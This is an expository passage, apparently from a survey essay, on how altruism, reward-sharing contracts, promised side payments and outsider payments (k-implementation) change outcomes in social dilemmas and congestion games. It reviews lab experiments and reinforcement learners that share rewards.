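A selfish player 1 leaves road A because moving lowers their own cost by 1.5. This raises player 2's cost by 2, but it also gives player 2 a reason to move, and once both have moved their total cost is as low as possible. If *w* is 3/4 or more, player 1 stays on A to spare player 2 the extra cost, and the total stays at 16. The price of anarchy in this game therefore rises from 1 to 16/15. The best outcome is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, so altruistic players can still reach it if they expect it.

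The increase is small, but the reason for it is general. Chen and colleagues explain that a player who changes its choice may affect many others, and an altruistic player gives these effects more weight, so it may stay where a selfish player would leave. This can also improve the best equilibrium. In the games that Caragiannis and colleagues studied, the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + *w*) times the optimum. This bound falls from 2 for selfish players (*w* = 0) to 1 for fully altruistic ones (*w* = 1), because no single player can lower the total cost by moving away from an optimal outcome.

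Altruism can do much more harm when players split the fixed costs of the facilities they use. Suppose two players share a facility that costs 3, and another that costs 1 would serve them both equally well. A selfish player switches to pay 1 instead of 1.5, and the other follows to avoid paying 3 alone. A player with a weight of 1/3 or more has no reason to switch alone, because switching would save it 0.5 but cost the other player an extra 1.5. For games of this kind with *n* players, Chen and colleagues find a price of anarchy of *n*/(1 − *w*), which grows without limit as *w* approaches 1. Two full altruists could keep paying for the old facility however expensive it was, because if one switched alone, the two together would be paying for both facilities.

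In other games, altruism does help. Milchtaich shows that it can't make equilibria worse if the players can always get from one pattern of traffic to another by moving one at a time, without the traffic on any road moving away from its final level. He also assumes that the cost each extra user adds to the total doesn't fall as a road fills up. In his example, the players can't get from the worse equilibrium to the best outcome this way, because any single move changes the traffic on C or D, and each must end with the same traffic it started with.

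Altruism also helps in large populations where no single driver noticeably affects traffic. Altruistic drivers in the model then consider how much a small increase in traffic on their route would slow everyone else. If all drivers have the same level of altruism *w* and delays rise in proportion to traffic, possibly from a fixed minimum, Chen and colleagues find that the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + 2*w* − *w*²). This bound falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers (*w* = 0) to 1 for fully altruistic ones (*w* = 1).

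The result may not hold if only some drivers are altruistic. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that adding altruists to a selfish population can make congestion worse on some networks. They look for conditions that guarantee an improvement, focusing on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side.

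## Payments that the players promise each other

A sharing contract changes what CDT agents do only if they accept it. A CDT agent decides whether to sign the same way it makes any other choice, so it signs if it expects to get more by signing than by refusing. That comparison depends on what would happen without the contract.

### A contract that binds only if both sign

Suppose the players in the running example can sign a contract to keep 0.7 of their rewards, and it takes effect only if both sign. With the contract, cooperating is dominant and each gets 3. Without it, defecting is dominant and each gets 1. Players who foresee this face the following choice:

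| | Column signs | Column refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Signing is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better. If *q* is the probability that the other player signs, signing is worth 1 + 2*q* and refusing is worth 1. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, but a CDT agent will sign if it has any doubt that the other will refuse.

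The contract binds the players only if both sign. If it also bound a lone signer, that player would give away 0.3 of its reward. This isn't enough to make the other player cooperate, so both would defect, and the signer would get 0.7 and the other 1.3. Signing would then be worthwhile only if *q* were above 0.15.

Weak dominance doesn't make the contract fair. Suppose the row player can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the column player. It could propose to keep 4/5 of its own reward while the column player keeps only 1/6 of its own. Cooperating is still dominant for both under this contract, which leaves the row player with 4.9 and the column player with 1.1. A CDT agent in the column player's position signs, because 1.1 is more than the 1 it would get without the contract.

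In Chicken, signing isn't even weakly dominant, because a player who is sure that the other will cooperate expects 4 without a contract and only 3 with one. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates when there is no contract, the player expects 1 + 2*p* from cooperating and 4*p* from defecting. It signs if *p* is below 3/4 and refuses if *p* is above 3/4, because defecting then yields more than the 3 it would get with a contract. If *p* is above 3/4 for both players, both refuse, both defect and both get 0.

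An unequal contract could persuade one confident player to accept it. Suppose the row player is sure that the column player will give way, and the column player expects to, so without a contract the row player would get 4 and the column player 1. If the row player gives away 1/4 of its reward and the column player gives away 0.62 of its own, cooperating is dominant for both, and they get about 4.1 and 1.9. No contract can satisfy two players who each expect 4, because the largest total in the game is 6.

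Willis and colleagues claim that signing can't be rational for every belief in any partial dilemma. This seems too strong for their version of Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each player 4, the highest reward in the game. A player can't lose by signing, even if it was already sure that the other would cooperate.

### When one player commits first

Players who can't sign a joint contract may still be able to bind themselves one at a time. Suppose the row player commits to giving the column player a fixed share of its reward, while the column player keeps all of its own. If the column player cooperates, its own reward falls by 1 and the row player's rises by 3. The column player therefore cooperates if its share of the row player's reward is more than 1/3.

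The row player still defects, since it keeps part of the extra 1 and receives none of the column player's reward. It earns 4 and gives away slightly more than 4/3, which leaves it with about 2.67 and the column player with about 1.33. Both do better than the 1 they would have gotten without the commitment, so a CDT agent that can make this commitment will make it, even if it expects nothing in return.

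The column player can now do the same. The row player keeps 2/3 of its own reward, so it loses 2/3 by cooperating and gains 3 times the share it receives of the column player's reward. A share slightly above 2/9 is therefore enough to make it cooperate. The column player still wants to cooperate, because its share of the row player's reward is unchanged and it now keeps less of its own.

| Shares given away | What the players do | Row's final reward | Column's final reward |
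|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| **Row 1/3** | Only column cooperates | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| **Row 1/3, column 2/9** | Both cooperate | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| **Row 1/4, column 1/4** | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The figures are for shares at the thresholds, and the actual shares must be slightly larger. The column player's commitment raises the total by 2, and the column player keeps almost all of this because it offers just enough to change the row player's action.

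A row player who foresees this response offers less. If it gives away slightly more than 1/4, the column player does best by giving away slightly less than 1/4, so both cooperate and each ends up with about 3. If the row player gives away less than 1/4, the column player prefers to buy the row player's cooperation while defecting itself, which leaves the row player with at most about 1.33. A row player with foresight therefore does best by offering just over 1/4, and the two commitments together have almost the same effect as a joint contract in which each player keeps a share of 3/4.

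If the column player doesn't respond to that offer, a share of 1/4 is too small to change what it does, so both defect and the row player gets 0.75. A share of 1/3 gives the row player 2.67 whether or not the column player responds. The smaller offer is therefore better only if the row player thinks a response is more than about 85 percent likely.

Willis and colleagues mention another kind of one-sided commitment, which Deng and Conitzer call disarmament. A player gives up some of its acts, or promises to limit how often it uses them. In the running example, a player who only gives up defecting gets 0, because this doesn't change the other player's rewards. The commitment is useful only if it gives the other player a reason to cooperate.

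### Varian's compensation mechanism

A player can promise to pay another for a particular act instead of sharing everything it earns. The economist Ronald Coase gave the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and do damage that outweighs the rancher's benefit. Even if the law allows this, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer cattle. Coase argued that the parties will reach the efficient outcome whichever side the law favours, provided that property rights are clear, bargaining is free and both are fully informed.

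In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is in the position of both the farmer and the rancher. In 1994 Hal Varian proposed a two-stage procedure for problems of this kind, called the compensation mechanism. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) applies it to the prisoner's dilemma. In the first stage, the players simultaneously make binding offers to pay each other for cooperating, and each chooses the amount it will pay. In the second stage, they see both offers and play the game.

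The game is easiest to solve backwards, starting from the second stage. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so a player cooperates if the other has offered more than 1 for it. The payment a player has promised doesn't affect its own choice, because that payment depends only on what the other player does.

Whatever the other player offers in the first stage, an offer slightly above 1 brings the player who makes it a benefit of 3, a smaller offer brings nothing, and a larger one wastes money. To see that it should offer slightly more than 1, a CDT agent therefore only needs to know the other player's rewards and that the other player will take the better-paid act. Both players make this offer and cooperate, and their payments cancel out.

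If only the row player makes a promise, it can get the column player to cooperate by paying about 1, which leaves it with 3. If it promises a share of its reward instead, it has to give away 4/3, because the share also applies to the extra reward it gets by defecting. This difference disappears when both players make promises. If each offers exactly 1 for the other's cooperation, the final rewards are the same as under a contract in which each player keeps 3/4 of its own reward, and both players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

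Varian's solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best at every stage, including after unexpected offers. In the running example, the only such equilibrium with mutual cooperation has both players offering exactly 1 and cooperating, although they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If money comes in small coins, a cautious player can offer one coin more.

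Promised payments can divide the gains very differently from reward sharing. In the earlier version of the game with the row player's rewards doubled, the row player needs a payment of 2 to cooperate, and the column player still needs 1. If each pays the other the amount needed, the row player ends up with 7 and the column player with 2. Under a contract in which each kept 3/5 of their own reward, they would get 4.8 and 4.2. Both players do better under either arrangement than under mutual defection, so each has a reason to accept either one, but they will disagree about which to use.

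The offers are harder to predict when a player's gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. Charness and colleagues use a game in which the row player gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator and 20 by defecting against a defector, while the column player gains 8 and 16. The table shows the game before and after the row player offers 12 and the column player offers 16.

| | No payments | Offers of 12 and 16 |
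|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 40, 52 | 44, 48 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 8, 60 | 24, 44 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 52, 8 | 40, 20 |
| **Both defect** | 28, 24 | 28, 24 |

These offers overcome greed but not fear, so they turn the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt. A CDT agent in either role cooperates only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate.

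Offers from 8 to 16 by the row player and from 12 to 20 by the column player can be part of an equilibrium here. According to Charness and colleagues, the row player may not gain by cutting its offer from 12 to 11, because the column player may plan to defect if it gets less than 12, even though 11 would still make it worthwhile to cooperate with a cooperator. This threat is credible because mutual defection would also be an equilibrium after the smaller offer. In the running example, no such threat is credible, because any offer above 1 makes cooperating dominant.

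Equilibrium reasoning does rule out mutual defection after offers in this range. A column player who expected mutual defection could have offered slightly more than 20, which would have made cooperating dominant for the row player and left the column player with at least 39 instead of 24. Charness and colleagues doubt that people in an experiment would reason this far. They also cite Ziss, who showed in a comment on Varian's paper that the mechanism has no efficient equilibrium in some prisoner's dilemmas.

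### Promises that depend on both players' acts

Under Varian's mechanism, a player can promise payment only for the other player's cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, study players whose promised payments can depend on both players' actions. Both players make binding promises at the same time and at no cost, and everyone knows all the rewards. Even so, Jackson and Wilkie find that the outcome is not always efficient.

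A small change to the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation still gives the largest total, 6. If the players' promises lead both to cooperate, they have 6 to divide, so at least one of them gets 3 or less. Suppose this is the row player.

The row player could have made two different promises. It could have committed itself to defecting by promising the column player an enormous payment if the row player cooperated. It could also have promised the column player slightly more than 1 for cooperating with a defector. The column player would then have cooperated, since mutual defection would have given it only 1, and the row player would have ended up with almost 4.

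The column player can't protect itself by promising that, if it gives in to the row player's bribe, it will pay the row player a penalty. The row player would have to raise the bribe by the amount of the penalty, but it would get the same amount back when the penalty was paid. Each player can therefore secure almost 4, whatever the other promises. They can't both get that much out of a total of 6, so no set of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

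In the original running example, the same trick earns a player only 4 − 1 = 3, no more than mutual cooperation does. The trick is profitable when greed is larger than fear, because the manipulator gains more by defecting than it has to pay the other player for cooperating with a defector.

More freedom to make promises can therefore make the players worse off. Under Varian's rules, the changed game has an equilibrium in which each player offers 2 and both cooperate, because neither can commit to defecting. A joint contract that binds only if both sign would also work, as long as it ruled out further promises.

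With three or more players, equilibria that reach the welfare optimum are easier to sustain, because a player can promise to pay a penalty to someone other than the player trying to bribe it. The briber then has to cover the whole penalty without getting all of it back. But such promises can sustain a bad outcome just as well. In Symmetrical-3PD, suppose each player promises to pay a large sum, split equally between the other two, if it cooperates. To bribe another player to cooperate, a player would have to cover both halves of the penalty but would receive only one. With large enough penalties, no player can get more than 1 by changing its own promises, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

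*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players achieve more efficiency of a certain kind when they take turns making binding offers before the game than when they make their offers simultaneously.

### Laboratory experiments

*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested the compensation mechanism with people. Charness and colleagues then tested it in three games where the equilibrium offers leave both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria. The table gives the rewards and the percentage of cooperative choices in each game.

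| | 1999 game | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 6, 7 | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 0, 11 | 8, 60 | 4, 60 | 8, 44 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 9, 0 | 52, 8 | 40, 8 | 52, 0 |
| **Both defect** | 3, 4 | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| **Cooperation without payments** | 26% | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| **Cooperation with payments** | 50.5% | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |

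In the 1999 game, the row player needs a payment of 3 to cooperate and the column player needs 4. If offers must be whole numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which each player offers one unit more than necessary, which makes cooperating strictly dominant. Andreoni and Varian call the support for the mechanism encouraging, and they found some evidence that a taste for cooperation and equity may have played a part.

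Charness and colleagues ran nine sessions with 16 participants each at the University of California, Santa Barbara. For each game, participants could promise payments in two sessions and could not in the third. They played 25 rounds for rewards in cents, with partners and roles redrawn at random each round. They did not know that their partners always came from the same group of four. This could have encouraged some reciprocity, although the players were anonymous. It doesn't explain the difference between the sessions with and without payments, because both used the same procedure.

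Promised payments roughly quadrupled cooperation in all three games. Cooperation also depended on the size of the offers, and was lowest when they left someone with a reason to defect against a cooperator. The cooperation rate was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when the offers made at least one player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator, and another 18 to 38 points higher when both players did strictly better by cooperating with a cooperator.

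Charness and colleagues say that an offer that leaves a player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting resembles an insultingly small offer in a bargaining game. If the column player cooperates in Game 1, an offer of 12 leaves the row player with 40 whether it cooperates or defects, but the column player gains 32 if the row player cooperates. A row player that is sure the column player will cooperate can therefore punish it by defecting, without lowering its own expected payoff. So a player who wants cooperation should offer slightly more than theory requires.

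Their statistical analysis, which covers offers that made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, also fits how a CDT agent would treat the payments. Each extra cent offered to a player raised that player's probability of cooperating by three or four percentage points. The amount the player had promised to pay, which would not affect a CDT agent's choice, had no significant effect.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In Game 1, when the offers were equal and large enough to leave neither player indifferent, both players cooperated in 94 percent of 17 cases. When the offers were unequal but still large enough, both cooperated in 60 to 65 percent of cases. In Game 2, both players offered 9 in 27 cases and then both cooperated in 23 of them. The players may have taken equal offers as a sign that the other understood the problem, which would give a CDT agent a reason to raise its estimate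 of *p*. Charness and colleagues suggest something similar, but we can't tell from their data whether this was the reason or players simply liked equal payments.

Many people still defected. About 68 percent of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, so some of the defection came from offers that were too small. But even when the offers did make it an equilibrium and left neither player indifferent, both players cooperated in only 69 percent of cases in Game 1, 64 percent in Game 2 and 33 percent in Game 3. Game 3 has the smallest gain from cooperation, and it is the only one in which equilibrium reasoning often fails to rule out mutual defection.

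The participants were also unusual. Charness and colleagues recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science so that more of them would find the equilibrium offers. Other people might do worse. But without payments, these students cooperated about as rarely as participants in earlier studies, which suggests that they weren't especially cooperative to begin with.

### Enforcing the promises

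In both experiments, the players couldn't break their promises. Outside a laboratory, someone or something has to make sure they pay. In the running example, each player gets 3 if the promises are reliable and 1 if they aren't, so each would be willing to spend up to 2 on enforcement.

One method is to deposit the money in advance with a neutral third party, which adds no money of its own. The row player could deposit 1.1, which the third party would pay to the column player if the column player cooperated and otherwise return to the row player. Charness and colleagues note that such deposits and performance bonds are common in construction and real estate. They also give the example of two firms in a joint venture that each promise to reward the other for making a full effort.

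A player with no money to deposit can sometimes pay from its winnings. In the running example, a row player that has promised slightly more than 1 has to pay only if the column player cooperates, and in that case the row player has received 3. A court or an automatic contract could take the payment out of the 3.

Enforcement also depends on what others can observe. A payment for cooperating requires evidence of what the other player did. Charness and colleagues point out that firms can rarely observe effort perfectly, but may be able to observe things correlated with it, such as particular investments. A sharing contract instead requires a measure of each player's reward, and a player might try to hide their reward. Willis and colleagues prefer sharing rewards because listing a payment for every act in every situation can be burdensome in a game with many steps, whereas the players have to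 agree on their shares only once, before the game starts.

Willis and colleagues add that reputation and social pressure are sometimes enough to make people keep their promises. Artificial agents may also be able to submit computer programs to play for them. Each program could inspect or simulate the others beforehand to check that they will keep the agreement. If it can't confirm this, it can defect, so a player who submits an unreliable program loses the others' cooperation.

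An authority can also refuse to enforce promises that help firms collude. Because promised payments succeeded in their experiment, Charness and colleagues argue that the law should ensure that collusive side contracts are illegal.

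## Payments promised by an outsider

An authority that can enforce players' promises can also offer them its own money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, ask how cheaply an outsider can influence players' choices this way. The outsider can only promise the players payments, which may depend on what all of them do. It can't forbid an act, change the rules or make anyone pay. One of their examples is a network manager who can't simply change the network's communication protocols.

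The outsider chooses one or more acceptable outcomes. It succeeds if every combination of acts that are undominated given the promised payments leads to one of these outcomes. An act is dominated if some other act is never worse and sometimes better. A CDT agent avoids a dominated act unless it is certain that the other players will act in a way that makes that act as good as the one that dominates it.

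The *k* in the paper's title is a limit on what the outsider actually pays. It excludes payments that would be due only if someone chose a dominated act.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt

In the running prisoner's dilemma, suppose the outsider promises 1 to each player if both cooperate and 2 to a player who cooperates alone. In Stag Hunt (the version where mutual cooperation gives each player 4), the outsider promises only the payment of 2 to a lone cooperator.

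| | Prisoner's dilemma | With promises | Stag Hunt | With promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 0, 4 | 2, 4 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 4, 0 | 4, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating now gives a player the same reward as defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other player defects. Both players cooperate, and the outsider pays 2 in total. (As with Varian's mechanism, a slightly larger payment would break the tie.) The outsider can't pay less, because a player facing a cooperator gives up 1 by cooperating, and the outsider has to make up that loss for each player when both cooperate.

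In Stag Hunt, the promise insures each player against the other's defection, making cooperation better than defection by 1 whether the other player cooperates or defects. Both players therefore cooperate, and the outsider pays nothing because neither cooperates alone.

Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) use the same promises in a story in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*. Two of Al Capone's robbers can stay silent or testify against each other. Their rewards, counted in years saved from a four-year sentence, match the running example. Capone promises each robber money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a robber who stays silent while the other testifies. The gang saves four years and Capone pays the equivalent of two. Eidenbenz and colleagues call this difference of two the leverage of the outcome. In general, with benefit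 *b* and cost *c*, the players' rewards rise by 2(*b* − *c*) and the outsider pays 2*c*, so by this measure the intervention is worthwhile only if *b* is more than twice *c*.

### When promises cost nothing

An outsider can secure mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt without paying anything, because mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, in any finite game where every player has at least two acts, an outsider can secure an outcome at zero cost if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no player gains by changing their own act alone, so the outsider doesn't need to pay players to do their part when everyone else does theirs. It only needs to promise large enough payments to players who do their part when someone else doesn't. These promises make doing their part the dominant choice for each player, so everyone does it and the outsider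 pays nothing.

For any other outcome, the lowest cost is the sum, over all players, of:

(the most the player could get by choosing its own act while the others keep to theirs) − (what it gets in the chosen outcome)

For mutual cooperation, the formula gives (4 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and (4 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 0 in Stag Hunt. Like the selfishness level, it leaves out what players would gain by defecting against defectors. But the outsider's promises remove that incentive too, so they make cooperation dominant and not just an equilibrium.

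Chicken and Stag Hunt have the same self-interest level, 2/3, but in Chicken the outsider must pay 2 to secure mutual cooperation. The outsider might instead accept a total reward of 5 rather than 6 by having only one player defect. This outcome is an equilibrium in Chicken, so the outsider can secure it without paying anything.

Promises can also settle which of several equilibria the players reach. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from the fast provider and 4 from the slow one, or half as much if both choose the same provider. The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now dominant for agent 1 and slow for agent 2, so they get 6 and 4 and the outsider pays nothing. In a symmetric game like this one, reward exchange can't settle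 which equilibrium the players reach.

Agent 2 might complain about getting 4. The outsider can instead toss a coin, privately tell each agent which provider to use, and promise a large payment to an agent that follows its advice when the other doesn't. Each agent then expects 5. If the agents randomised independently, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would expect only 3.6. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the outsider can enforce such advice without paying anything whenever each player would want to follow it if the others did.

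An outsider can bring about a bad equilibrium, like a good one, without having to deliver what was promised. In the Capone story, each robber can also confess, which gives both of them the full four years. Testifying is never worse than confessing, but mutual confession is still an equilibrium, since neither robber can shorten his sentence by changing his act alone. Suppose the police commander promises to take two years off the sentence of a robber who confesses while the other testifies. The commander also promises that a robber who confesses while the other stays silent will go free and get a share of the loot worth another year. These promises make confessing dominant, so both robbers confess. The commander then owes neither reward, and the robbers serve eight years between them instead of six.

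### Finding the cheapest promises

The formula is easy to apply to a single target. With thirty players who can each cooperate or defect, the outsider makes 30 comparisons, one for each player's gain from defecting alone. To handle all the remaining cases, the outsider promises that if anyone defects, each player who cooperates will receive a payment larger than any possible gain from defecting. The linear program for sharing contracts needs billions of conditions for a group of this size.

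The problem is much harder if the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, but accepting several can save a lot of money. In one game from Eidenbenz and colleagues, it costs the outsider 11 to secure any particular one of four outcomes, but only 2 to ensure that the result is one of the four.

Monderer and Tennenholtz argued that finding the lowest cost for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every large game. They also gave a fast method for a variant in which every act in the target set has to remain undominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues found mistakes in both the hardness proof and the fast method. The proof translates logical formulas into games, where a cost of 2 is supposed to be achievable only if the formula can be true, but some formulas that can't be true also give a cost of 2. The fast method sometimes gives a cost that is too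 high, in one case 5 when 3 is enough.

*Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gives two new proofs that the original problem is hard, one with six players and one with two. In the two-player proof, an act also counts as dominated if a random mixture of other acts beats it. *Game Implementation* (2022) likewise finds the problem NP-hard for two players. Good approximations exist, though. Deng and colleagues limit the payment to each player separately, and on 500 random two-player games their method came within 1 percent of the lowest total cost on average.

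### Fines and taxes

An outsider that can take money as well as give it doesn't have to pay anything, even in the prisoner's dilemma. As shown earlier, a fine larger than the gain from defecting makes cooperation dominant, so nobody has to pay it. Deng and colleagues remark in a footnote that unlimited negative payments would always solve the outsider's problem.

A CDT agent only compares its acts with each other, so a payment of 1 for cooperating and a fine of 1 for defecting have the same effect on its choice. Each player finishes with 4 under the payment and 3 under the fine, but the outsider pays 2 in the first case and nothing in the second. An outsider could also collect 1 from both players in advance and return it to those who cooperate, which amounts to fining those who defect.

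A tax can be useful when the outsider knows how much defecting harms the other player but not how much the defector gains. Suppose the outsider taxes defection at 3, the amount that a defector withholds from the other player. A player then defects only if it gains more than 3, in which case defecting also raises the total reward.

Drivers on a toll road, by contrast, pay even when traffic flows as well as it can. Eidenbenz and colleagues cite work by Cole and others on networks where each user chooses the quickest route. If all the traffic has the same origin and destination, charges on the links can remove all the inefficiency these choices cause, even when the users differ from each other.

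All these schemes require the outsider to be able to collect money from the agents. A private company can offer money to two rival firms, but it can't fine them unless they have agreed to it. It also can't collect the advance payment of 1 without their agreement, although two CDT agents could agree to pay it through a contract that binds only if both sign.

### When players doubt the outsider

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the players believe the outsider will pay. But after a one-shot game, a self-interested outsider has no more reason to keep its promises than the players have to keep theirs, so its promises need the same kinds of enforcement.

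In the prisoner's dilemma, an honest outsider has to pay more if the players doubt its promise. If they think there is only an even chance of payment, it has to promise each of them 2 for cooperating with a cooperator, and it then pays 4 in total. In Stag Hunt, the outsider can double its promise to a lone cooperator without paying anything. It could even succeed with no money, as long as the players didn't know it had none. If they insist on a deposit, slightly more than 1 is enough, because at most one player can be a lone cooperator, and the outsider gets the deposit back.

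A player who believes the promise will cooperate, whatever it thinks the other player believes. But if the other player doesn't believe the promise and defects, the outsider has to pay, so the outsider can count on paying nothing only if both players are convinced.

It also depends on nobody making mistakes, as Monderer and Tennenholtz acknowledge. If each player in Stag Hunt defects by accident 1 percent of the time, a promise of 2 costs the outsider only about 0.04 per game on average. The same error rate could ruin an outsider who had promised enormous sums.

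Large promises also give agents a reason to collude, a problem that Monderer and Tennenholtz leave for later work and Eidenbenz and colleagues assume does not arise. In the example with two service providers, the agents would have 10 between them without colluding, but they could agree to both choose fast, collect the promised 10 and divide a total of 16. The outsider could have prevented this by promising only slightly more than 1 to agent 1 and slightly more than 4 to agent 2. These smaller promises would still have made the agents' acts dominant, and the agents would have gained nothing by colluding.

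Monderer and Tennenholtz also leave open what happens when several outsiders want different outcomes. The Capone story suggests that the outsider who wants an equilibrium has the advantage. If Capone and the commander make their offers at the same time, confessing is still dominant. To win the robbers back, Capone would have to offer more for mutual silence and then pay it, while the commander could keep promising more without ever having to pay.

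### What the outsider has to observe and know

The promises so far depend on what each player does. Suppose the outsider in the prisoner's dilemma can see only how many players cooperated. Each player's cooperation raises that number by one, so each player's payment must rise by at least 1 with each increase. The cheapest promise is then 1 to each player if one cooperates and 2 to each if both do, which costs 4 instead of 2 when both cooperate. With ten players who each lose 1 by cooperating, the cost rises from 10 to 100. Fining the whole group for each defector would avoid this expense, but cooperators would also have to pay if someone defected.

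Schwartzbach (2022) proves more generally that payments can bring about any desired set of utilities only if whoever administers them can essentially infer everything that happened. As the example shows, an outsider can get two players to cooperate in one particular game with less information, but it may have to pay more because of what it can't see.

Not knowing the players' rewards can be worse. If the outsider always wants cooperation and knows only that cooperating costs each player either 1 or 2, it can promise 2 and risk overpaying. But if it wants different acts in different situations, there may be no promise that works. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a player who privately learns which of two situations it is in. The outsider wants it to choose act U in the first and act D in the second. Against one of the other player's acts, U gives the player 7 less than D in the first situation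 and 1 more in the second. The payment for U would therefore have to be at least 7 higher than the payment for D in the first situation, and at least 1 lower in the second. No offer can do both, because the outsider sees only the act and must offer the same payments in both situations. If it could see the situation, it could get the outcome it wants without paying anything, because that outcome is an equilibrium in both.

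Outsiders don't always need to know the players' rewards. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that in certain auctions for bundles of goods, an outsider who doesn't know what the goods are worth to the buyers can still get them to use a simplified form of bidding at zero cost. The outsider checks only that each bid has the agreed form, and the auction's rules remove any reason for buyers to lie about their values when they bid in that form.

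Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, weaken a different assumption, that players can work out which acts are dominated. Their players repeat a game and learn from the results. Zhang and colleagues assume only that, over enough rounds, a player's average reward is hardly worse than if it had always used its best single act. An outsider with a fixed total budget can't steer such players indefinitely, because the budget eventually becomes too small, relative to the number of rounds, to affect what they learn. But the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. If the players move only once in each round, the outsider pays them a little for the target act and compensates them when others deviate. Its average payment is then at most a constant divided by the fourth root of the number of rounds, so sixteen times as many rounds halve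 this limit.

Games with several moves per round are harder to steer if the outsider sees only the moves that players actually make. In one version of Stag Hunt that Zhang and colleagues describe, making cooperation dominant for the second player requires a payment that the outsider would also owe when both players cooperate, so the outsider can't rely on a promise it never has to pay. They prove that a fixed limit on the payment in each round can make steering impossible in such games, even towards the best equilibrium. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, the outsider can still succeed and its average payment still shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on that average takes 256 times as many rounds.

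## Learning agents that exchange rewards

In most of the examples so far, the players know the rewards and work out which act is best. A reinforcement learner starts without knowing the rewards, so it tries different acts and repeats those that bring more reward than it expected. In independent training, each agent learns only from its own observations, acts and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

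Suppose two such agents play the running example many times. One cooperates with probability *x* and the other with probability *p*. A player gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if it defects itself, so the first agent's expected reward is:

3*p* + (1 − *x*)

The agent can always raise this by lowering *x*, whatever the value of *p*. If it adjusts *x* in small steps towards higher reward, it ends up defecting, and the other agent does too. Each loses more from the other's defection than it gains from its own, but nothing in its experience connects that loss with its own choices. (Which decision rule trained agents follow in general is a separate question.)

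If the agents share their rewards and each keeps a share *s*, the first agent's expected reward becomes:

*s*(3*p* + 1 − *x*) + (1 − *s*)(3*x* + 1 − *p*)

Raising *x* now changes this by 3 − 4*s* times the increase, which is positive when *s* is below the one-shot threshold of 3/4. A CDT agent that knows the rewards cooperates below the threshold, but a learner also has to notice the advantage. Cooperating is better than defecting by 0.2 at a kept share of 0.7, and by 1 at a kept share of 0.5. If the rewards are equally noisy, an advantage five times smaller takes roughly 25 times as many trials to detect. Agents can therefore keep defecting for a long time under a contract that gives them the right incentive.

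### Games with many steps

A Markov game is played over many steps. At each step the game is in some state, such as the positions of all the agents and apples on a map. The agents act at the same time, and each receives a reward. The current state and everyone's acts determine the probability of each possible next state. Often the agents see only part of the state.

An agent in such a game learns a policy, which gives the probability of each act given what the agent has observed. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are its rewards at successive steps and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

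*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by Willis and three colleagues, applies the words "cooperation" and "defection" to whole policies, because a single step left or right is neither. It calls a game a Markov social dilemma if the game has cooperative and defecting policies that meet the conditions for a one-shot social dilemma. One of these conditions is that the total reward always rises when an agent switches to a cooperative policy.

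The self-interest level is then the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while each still does better with a cooperative policy, whichever of these policies the others use. As in one-shot games, it can't be lower than 1/*n* for *n* agents.

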